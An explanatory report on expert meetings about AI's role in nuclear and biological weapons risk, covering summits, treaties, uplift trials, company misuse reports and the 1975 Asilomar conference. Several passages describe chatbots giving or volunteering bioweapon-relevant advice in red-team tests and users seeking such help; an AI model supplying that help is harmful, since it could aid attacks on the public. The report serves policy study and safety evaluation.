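# Expert meetings on the misuse of AI for nuclear and biological weapons

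## What are these meetings, and what dangers do they discuss?

Since 2023, scientists, AI developers, weapons specialists and government officials have met repeatedly to discuss how artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a nuclear or biological catastrophe. Most of these are expert meetings, in which the organisers choose whom to invite and ask the participants for a shared judgement or a recommendation. The meetings have no power to make law, so any change depends on a company later altering its practice or a government later writing a rule.

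Diplomats classify talks of this kind by who takes part. In track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts. Track 2 talks include only outside experts, often from rival countries. This is useful because a professor or a retired general can try out an idea that a serving diplomat could not raise without seeming to commit a government.

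### The forms they take

At a scientists' conference, researchers meet, usually with people from related industries and agencies, to work out what their field should do. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research centre in Monterey, California, held one at the nearby Asilomar Conference Grounds on 8–9 April 2026. According to CNS (2026), more than 100 people from AI companies, American national laboratories, foreign ministries and universities took part. The conference produced a set of principles that are not binding on the participants.

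Policy workshops are smaller and usually produce a short report for officials. RAND, an American research institute, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, held one in Paris on 11 February 2025. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the policymakers and technical experts there recommended. In a tabletop exercise, participants make decisions in a fictional crisis so that the organisers can see where plans and lines of authority fail. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran one called Clade X in Washington on 15 May 2018, in which former American officials played presidential advisers during an invented pandemic.

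A laureates' assembly relies on prestige and addresses leaders and the public directly, rather than through specialists. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reported that the participants urged world leaders to halt the arms races in both AI and nuclear weapons.

Track 2 dialogues are quieter and run for longer. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026, two participants published proposals for limits on military AI, described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Neither government has formally adopted them, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*.

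Participants in a government summit do speak for states. The United Kingdom held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, and 28 countries and the European Union endorsed its declaration. Such declarations are political commitments with no legal force, so parliaments and regulators at home are still left to make the rules.

Some meetings fit more than one of these categories. RAND and NTI held their workshop alongside a summit. Asilomar was a scientists' conference, but foreign ministries also sent people, which made it somewhat like a track 1.5 talk.

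### What the meetings are for

Much of the work is agreeing what the risk is. The programme for the April conference, CNS's *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), set aside the opening session for defining the risks, before any discussion of remedies. Participants in the Paris workshop wanted to move away from broad scenarios towards measurable indicators. They favoured "if–then" thresholds, where a particular safeguard follows if a test shows that a model has reached a certain hazardous capability. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree on how to respond to a test result.

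Meetings also pool knowledge that no single profession has. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI developers, governments and security experts "each see only part of the picture". A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, will probably be the first to notice a new capability. Weapons specialists are better placed to judge whether that capability would matter to a real weapons programme, but they rarely see a model before its release. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, conclude that the two groups need a standing forum to decide together which capabilities call for scrutiny or limits. All of these writers belong to the CNS team that organised the April conference and is planning the next one, so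 they are arguing for their own project. Still, the gap they describe is real, because neither a company's safety team nor a foreign ministry employs many people who understand both subjects.

Some meetings try to set norms, or shared expectations of what a responsible laboratory or state does where no law yet applies. Shaw and colleagues call this aim anticipatory arms control, which means seeking restraint before a technology is militarised or becomes hard to restrict. They reason that few people will want to give up a capability once a company has released it or military planners have come to depend on it. But acting early means relying on forecasts, and a rule aimed at the wrong danger can be hard to withdraw.

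Most workshops and track 2 dialogues aim to advise governments. In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, brought together experts from academia, industry and government. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which the federation published in January 2026, lists the resulting policy options. Seven months is quick for a conference report, but an AI developer may release several models in that time. The laureates who met at the Vatican instead called on the public to mobilise, because they believed leaders would not restrain themselves unprompted.

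### The dangers under discussion

The danger most people think of first is that an AI system helps someone acquire a weapon. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent the use of AI to create biological weapons. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reports their warning that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on many biotechnology questions.

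Making a pathogen takes more than answering questions well. Specialists use the word "uplift" for how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with an AI system than with other available sources, and they disagree about how large it is. Herzog and colleagues cite a 2026 safety report which found that several developers had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. These restrictions are a precaution, not evidence that the models do help.

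The concern extends beyond general chatbots to biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data. These tools can design proteins and may in future design more complex systems. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* acknowledges that turning such designs into a working biological agent is not trivial, but adds that the technical barriers continue to fall. The tools are dual-use, meaning that the capability that helps a researcher design a vaccine may also help someone who intends harm. Banning them would therefore set back medicine considerably, and much of the discussion at meetings is about narrower safeguards.

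Some potential users already have technical expertise. Shaw and colleagues think most of the risk lies between a terrorist group building a "bomb in a cave" and AI causing human extinction by itself. They think fear of the first and speculation about the second have taken up too much of the debate. A technically advanced state without nuclear weapons might use AI to get past the obstacles that have held it back, and a state that already has them might use it to design more sophisticated warheads.

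AI inside nuclear command systems is a separate worry. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, are the systems through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. AI in these systems could sort sensor data, estimate whether an attack is under way or suggest responses. If it misreads a signal, a leader may have only minutes to decide what to do, and people under pressure tend to trust a machine's output, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Because of AI, leaders might also believe they have a brief advantage that they must use or lose. The stakes are high because the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

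As a remedy, most experts propose meaningful human control, the requirement that people rather than machines decide on the use of nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping endorsed the underlying principle in November 2024, but governments have no common definition of meaningful human control. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, warned that Washington and Beijing could use the same words to justify quite different degrees of automation.

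The other recurring subject is AI-assisted attacks on facilities. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) calls for defences against physical attacks and cyberattacks on nuclear and biological sites, including attempts to steal material or commit sabotage. Recent models have made such cyberattacks less hypothetical. On 7 April 2026, the day before the Asilomar conference opened, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software.

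The meetings discuss AI in nuclear command alongside terrorism and proliferation, although it isn't misuse by an outsider. The state that owns the weapons installs the software lawfully, perhaps hoping to make mistakes less likely, and experts fear error or haste. One reason to discuss these dangers together is that they overlap. A thief who steals nuclear material has overcome the hardest part of building a weapon, and a hacker who breaks into a command network could cause the kind of misjudgement that worries specialists in nuclear command. Herzog and colleagues offer a broader reason, which is that private companies are developing the relevant models much faster than the institutions responsible for preventing nuclear war and biological catastrophe can respond.

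Grouping these dangers helps bring people together, but it is less useful for choosing remedies. Restricting a public chatbot does not affect the software in a government's early-warning centre, and a pledge between two presidents will not stop a determined individual with a laboratory.

### Why nuclear and biological weapons differ

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, the scarce uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Producing it takes large industrial plants, and a usable arsenal also requires precision manufacturing, delivery systems and a chain of command. No chatbot supplies any of these. These requirements also make a weapons programme visible, since satellites can photograph the plants and inspectors can weigh and account for the material.

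Biological weapons depend more than nuclear weapons on knowledge, and on equipment that hospitals, universities and companies own in large numbers. AI could therefore more directly supply what a would-be attacker lacks. Shaw and colleagues say that cloud laboratories, which let customers run experiments remotely, could make specialist work more like an assisted routine. They also caution that engineering a pandemic would not be easy, because it still takes practical skill. They are more concerned that monitors may not know where to look until risky work is well advanced.

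This is why participants in the meetings mostly talk about biology when they discuss individuals and small groups. When they discuss nuclear weapons, they more often talk about states, their command systems and the security of their plants.

### The two treaties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970, and almost every state belongs to it, though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Its goals are to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, promote disarmament and support peaceful nuclear energy. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

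Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it about every five years and decide by consensus. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail, as The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail* reported. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to one regional issue, Iran. Agreement would have changed little for AI, because negotiators had already removed every reference to it from the draft. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

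The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Unlike the NPT, it has no verification system, so no inspectorate checks whether members comply. In December 2022 the members created a working group to recommend improvements, whose agenda included compliance and verification, according to an American government statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. In the summer of 2026 Shaw and colleagues wrote that the convention still lacked an effective mechanism for verifying compliance.

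### The general AI summits

If the treaty bodies cannot take up AI quickly, governments could discuss weapons at the AI summits instead. The summits made a promising start with *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern but did not mention nuclear or biological weapons. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states endorsed the declaration, all but Russia, Pakistan and North Korea.

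Ministers went further at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the European Union recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They cited the BWC but did not mention nuclear weapons. They hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the next summit, in France.

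That summit met in Paris in February 2025, and its final statement contains no thresholds and no mention of weapons. Its priorities were access to AI, innovation, jobs, energy use and international coordination. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom is on the published list of signatories (AI Action Summit, 2025). A note to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) restricts it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", which excludes nuclear command. Governments discuss military AI in a separate series of summits, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, but those also cover many topics besides nuclear weapons.

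The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, attracted the widest support and produced the most general text. Ninety countries, including the United States, China and Russia, eventually endorsed its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026), as did the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. The declaration has seven themes, including skills and energy efficiency, and does not mention weapons under any of them. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week strong on investment but found few binding commitments.

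Shaw and colleagues attribute the omission to breadth, arguing that nuclear and biological arms control can be overlooked in larger conversations about safety and innovation. The four texts largely support this explanation. Each added theme takes up negotiating time, and each added signatory can object to a sentence about weapons. Seoul is the exception, and it suggests that breadth makes agreement on weapons harder but not impossible, at least among a few dozen governments that have chosen safety as a main theme.

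Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists its two priorities as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Governments could raise biological weapons under the second priority.

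## What do the experts disagree about?

Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the people at the April 2026 conference were already largely convinced that AI would shape global security. Experts disagree, though, about whom AI would help and by how much. Some worry most about a person with no training, others about skilled scientists or governments. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows which of these groups will exploit AI first.

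The disagreement matters because lone attackers and state programmes call for different remedies. According to a policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker. A state programme can usually obtain both, so other states have to deter it.

### Novices in the laboratory

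Much of the early alarm came from demonstrations. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into a briefing next to the White House. According to a commentary from RAND, they held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. In April 2026 David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, said that one had volunteered parts of a hypothetical attack he hadn't thought to ask about. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. Casagrande and Relman are experts who can recognise a good answer, so their accounts don't show what a beginner could do with one.

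Test scores are more systematic. SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

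Sceptics doubt that this help carries over to a laboratory. In the Hindustan Times article on bioterrorism, Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The article adds that researchers must work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, a skill they cannot learn from a textbook alone. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people do not want to commit terrorism. According to the article, would-be terrorists rarely have the biological expertise and resources for a deadly attack. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will supply the missing expertise.

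In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The participants worked in the laboratory without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that modelled the main steps in making a virus. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

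Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). Because so few finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks, using a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that it helped at all. The AI group also led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, so AI may have helped people get further even though few finished.

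### What the null result can and cannot show

The result for the core sequence was null, meaning that the trial found no clear difference, but AI may still have made one. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, such as AI raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

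The result is still evidence against the more dramatic claims. According to the pooled estimate, novices using mid-2025 models are unlikely to see a gain of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task. Zhang and colleagues found a larger gain on computer-based tasks, which suggests that some of the benefit disappears in the laboratory, although they measured accuracy on questions rather than success at physical tasks.

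None of this establishes what 2026 models can do. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a study by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave wrong advice, so the participants' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. The advice had become more accurate by 2026. That makes the trial less reassuring, since developers can correct bad advice much faster than beginners can acquire practical skill. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. But more accurate advice doesn't ensure that a beginner can complete an experiment.

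Participants in the study also had an easier task than a real attacker in some ways, because they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the work. But participants had only eight weeks, and about four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined person might take longer and use the tools better.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that security specialists rely too heavily on attackers' lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice. Their argument is hard to reconcile with a trial in which more than nine in ten beginners failed in a stocked laboratory, but it is a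 reasonable warning against treating that failure rate as permanent.

The sources of this evidence overlap. SecureBio wrote the virology test, employs several of Zhang's co-authors and published both autumn 2026 articles. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the laboratory trial, although funders had no authority over its design. More trials by other groups would help.

### What the companies report

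AI companies have seen more recent models and more users than anyone else. They usually publish a new model with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of one such card, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic considered the risk remaining with safeguards in place "very low but not negligible".

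Anthropic's judgment is compatible with the laboratory trial, because it concerned a newer model and was cautiously worded ("probably crossed"). But Anthropic chooses the tests and interprets the results itself, and it has commercial reasons both to advertise a powerful model and to reassure customers that it is safe.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used the company's models for research that could support biological weapons. Two involved changes that might make viruses more dangerous, although such research can also help scientists develop vaccines or recognise a natural threat early. In a third, someone used a recent model to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application for research on weakening a virus. The other two concerned toxins, which the researchers mostly presented as possible medicines.

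Anthropic does not claim that any of these researchers intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In the two toxin cases, the company banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where customers may be located, not because it had found that anyone was building a weapon. In one of the virus cases, it judged that the researcher had received mainly clerical help, because safety filters had limited them to its weakest models. The company presents the cases as evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" regularly use its models for dual-use research, and says explicitly that they are not evidence that an attack is near.

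We can learn very little about novices from the five cases, since the users were all working scientists and several had state support. The cases suggest that skilled people find the models worth using even when they have to conceal who or where they are. It is unclear how common this is. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it regards as adversaries, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic was looking for state-linked users, so it could be expected to find some. It concludes that it should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users, which would also keep those customers on its own platform.

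### What states want

Nathan Paxton, who directs global biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, thinks capability may be the wrong thing to focus on when the user is a state. In the initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on 24 September 2026, he asks why a government would want a biological weapon. Such weapons could be cheap and devastating, but they are slow and unpredictable compared with the alternatives. Whether a government pursues one depends on larger goals, such as security, prestige or the survival of the regime. Watching a laboratory use AI reveals little about those goals, because the same tool is also used in medicine.

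Paxton then applies an argument by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that leaders act on their reading of ambiguous signals and tend to assume the worst of rivals. American politicians and executives want to keep China from sharing their advantage in AI, while some of the same circles warn that AI could end humanity. Chinese leaders might therefore see their exclusion as a threat. Suspicion in one area can spread to others, so they might also come to think the United States was more likely to seek biological weapons, and prepare accordingly. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one country takes measures it considers defensive, and another is alarmed by them and responds in kind.

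The argument is plausible, but Paxton offers it as a possibility and cites no evidence that Chinese leaders have changed their view. It also has little to do with a lone attacker, whose intentions do not depend on American export policy. Paxton notes that Google reported a single user trying to write a guide to developing a biological weapon. The user's purpose in such a case is fairly clear, and the open question is whether they could have succeeded.

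Policies that work against individuals could worsen relations between states. For example, blocking foreign users may deny help to a dangerous laboratory, but the Chinese government could see this as part of an attempt to gain superiority.

### Nuclear weapons and the limits of expertise

Experts disagree less about how much AI would help nuclear novices, who would still lack fissile material. It is harder to judge how much AI would help a country that already has the industry and some of the skills.

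Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI could replace some of the experts a weapons programme has traditionally needed. They count roughly ten technologically advanced NPT members that know how to produce nuclear fuel from start to finish but have not built weapons. For such a state, expertise and secrecy may be the remaining obstacles. Secrecy is easier at the final stage because a state can assemble a weapon in small facilities, away from the fuel plants that inspectors watch.

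To explore what AI might change, Allison and Herzog model a race between concealment and detection. They give each side a score and subtract detection from concealment, so a positive number means a secret programme has the advantage. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20. Concealment then improves along a smooth curve, driven by commercial technology, up to a ceiling that represents physical limits. Detection improves in occasional jumps, as it has in the past after a crisis exposed a failure.

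They assume that each of the ten states has a 0.5% chance per year of trying to build a secret weapon, which gives 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years on average. Once concealment is clearly ahead of detection, about 90% of attempts go undetected. If concealment tools double in capability every three years, they overtake detection after about 6.3 years. Over the 3.7 years left in the decade, that gives 0.05 × 0.9 × 3.7, or about 0.17 undetected attempts. If the tools double in capability every seven months, they overtake detection after about a year, and the figure rises to 0.40.

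| Concealment tools double every | Detection improves as before | Large early investment in detection | Detection as before, and more states try when the odds improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

*Expected undetected attempts to build a nuclear weapon over ten years, from Allison and Herzog.*

On these assumptions, better detection almost removes the risk when technology advances slowly but barely reduces it when technology advances fast. In the fastest case, Allison and Herzog would put more effort into restricting the technology and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

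They say the model is not a forecast. The result depends heavily on the assumed number of attempts. If each state is twice as likely to try, the figures in the first two columns double. The speeds are also taken from elsewhere. The seven-month figure describes how fast some general AI capabilities have grown, and nobody has shown that the ability to hide a weapons programme grows at the same rate.

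Other scholars expect less change. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery, who argues that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as many did in the past. They reply that, unlike earlier specialised equipment, AI is already in everyday commercial use, so states will have people who know how to work with it. This answers the concern about unfamiliar tools but not the one about weak organisations, because a government that cannot manage a large engineering project will not necessarily manage it better with advice from AI.

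### Between extinction and the "bomb in a cave"

The organisers of the Asilomar conference claim that most of the danger may lie between human extinction and a "bomb in a cave", and that the debate neglects this middle ground. Shaw and colleagues see it as mainly involving capable actors, including advanced states seeking a bomb and governments that bring AI into nuclear command. They also include the possibility that attackers could use AI to find weaknesses in civilian nuclear plants.

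Anthropic's cases give the claim some support because they involve trained scientists whose purposes the company could not determine. Allison and Herzog's work also supports it, but not independently, because Herzog is one of the organisers. The claim is stronger for nuclear weapons, where the difficulty of getting materials holds back the weakest actors whatever advice they receive. Those barriers are lower in biology, where Shaw and colleagues concede that the fear of weak actors is legitimate.

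They also conflate whether a risk is neglected with whether it is the largest. Nobody has measured how likely the dangers in the middle are compared with those at either end. If models do begin to give novices substantial practical help, the number of potential attackers would rise sharply, and the attention to novices would look justified.

### Which disputes a meeting can settle

Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful. One person may regard a 1.4-fold gain as modest, while another considers any increase unacceptable when the possible outcome is a pandemic. More data will not resolve that difference, but experts at a meeting can agree on what the evidence would have to show by setting an "if–then" threshold of the kind the Paris workshop favoured. They can also agree on which users a safety test should represent and on a common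 way for companies to report misuse.

Measuring the size of the uplift requires experiments. Given the completion rates Hong and colleagues observed, the standard formula implies that a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The trial should use current models and include people who have practised with them. Testing chatbots alone may not be enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, with biological AI tools may produce abilities that testing each separately would miss.

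Money is now available for such work. In the autumn of 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Its remit includes making sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Since the companies would be paying for research on their own products, sceptics and critics should agree on the design of any trial before it starts, and an expert meeting is a sensible place to do that.

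Experts have to rely on intelligence, inspections and history to judge how often a government will try to build a secret nuclear weapon, or whether it wants a biological one. These judgements will remain uncertain, and no laboratory trial can settle them. Misperception is easier to address through discussion, because American and Chinese experts can ask each other what a restriction on AI is for and how it looks from the other side, although they may not believe the answers.

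## What did the 1975 Asilomar conference achieve, and why is it the model?

Biologists in the 1970s also had to set rules for a new technique before anyone could measure its dangers. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA, and some feared that microbes carrying it would spread disease if they escaped from a laboratory. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar to decide how the work should continue. Sixteen months later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biological research, issued guidelines based largely on their conclusions. Scientists have tried to repeat that success ever since. The April 2026 conference used the same place and name, as did meetings on AI in 2017 and biotechnology in 2025.

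### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine DNA from a monkey virus with bacterial DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how Berg's student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan at a workshop in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues, some of whom were also worried, and that autumn he postponed the step involving *E. coli*. He then arranged a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, where about 100 scientists reviewed the dangers of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in people.

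Meanwhile, combining DNA was becoming much easier. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. When Boyer described what it could do at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers asked the chairs to make time to discuss the hazards, and the participants still there on the last morning voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

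The committee responded with a letter in *Science* in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The eleven signatories asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment, those that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would mean giving up some worthwhile research.

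Many scientists protested the 1974 pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody enforced it. By contrast, when the NIH began asking researchers to sign a safety agreement before receiving certain hybrid viruses, a number of them broke it, according to Fredrickson. The pause was probably easier to keep because it was short and public. A scientist who ignored it could hardly have published the results without the whole field noticing.

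### Three and a half days in February

Berg drew up the final invitation list himself. About 90 of the participants were American and about 60 came from twelve other countries. Nearly all the participants were chosen because they worked on the science. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the conference ended.

Three working groups had drafted rules, and Fredrickson describes strong objections to some of them. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without the panel's restrictions.

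Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, did the most to help the participants reach agreement. He promoted what they called biological containment, which meant working with bacteria and carrier DNA weakened so they would not survive outside the laboratory. This appealed to scientists because many of them faced having to move their experiments into high-security laboratories, which were scarce.

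On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if someone fell ill, and said the secretary of labor might have the final say over their experiments. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement. The next morning an overwhelming majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards, and at noon only four or five people voted against the statement as a whole. They included Watson and Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, who protested that he had not seen the final wording.

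### Matching containment to risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. This principle made agreement possible because participants who disagreed about how dangerous particular experiments were could still agree that a higher estimate called for stricter precautions. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that early estimates would be "difficult and intuitive". The statement defines four levels of containment, each adding precautions to the one before.

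| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room, weakened host bacteria | Unstudied DNA from warm-blooded animals |
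| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Some work with organisms that cause disease |

*Levels of containment in the 1975 summary statement, simplified.*

Suppose a biologist wants to copy random fragments of mouse DNA in bacteria. Berg and colleagues reasoned that DNA from warm-blooded animals is more likely than other animal DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so this experiment needs a moderate-risk laboratory and bacteria that grow poorly outside it. The same experiment with frog DNA needs only a low-risk laboratory and the safest bacteria available, unless the frog makes something dangerous, such as a toxin. Low-risk containment is also enough for a mouse fragment once the biologist has purified it, knows its function and can judge it non-toxic.

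The mouse experiment fell in the stricter class more because scientists knew too little about the fragment than because of any known danger, so those who wanted lighter rules had a reason to do the safety research. The statement left a few experiments off the scale and advised against doing them with the facilities then available. It named work with highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and large cultures making harmful products.

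The estimates could still be too high or too low. Grace (2015) notes in *The Asilomar Conference* that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had believed.

### Why it took effect

The new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting the day after the conference ended and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. They ranked physical containment from P1, the least strict, to P4, and set separate requirements for biological containment. Britain wrote its own guidelines. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the European Molecular Biology Organization left each country free to choose between the British and American versions.

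The NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for most of the research. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that any institution receiving NIH money had to comply, and still does. Without such a funder, a conference that reached the same conclusions would have had to rely on goodwill for years rather than months.

Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that a voluntary consensus was also easier to reach because there were so few people to persuade. The technique was specific enough for a scientist to tell whether an experiment fell under the rules. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, told Grace that the meeting depended on keeping to scientific questions. When researchers tried a similar process for stem cells, where the dispute was largely moral, it failed.

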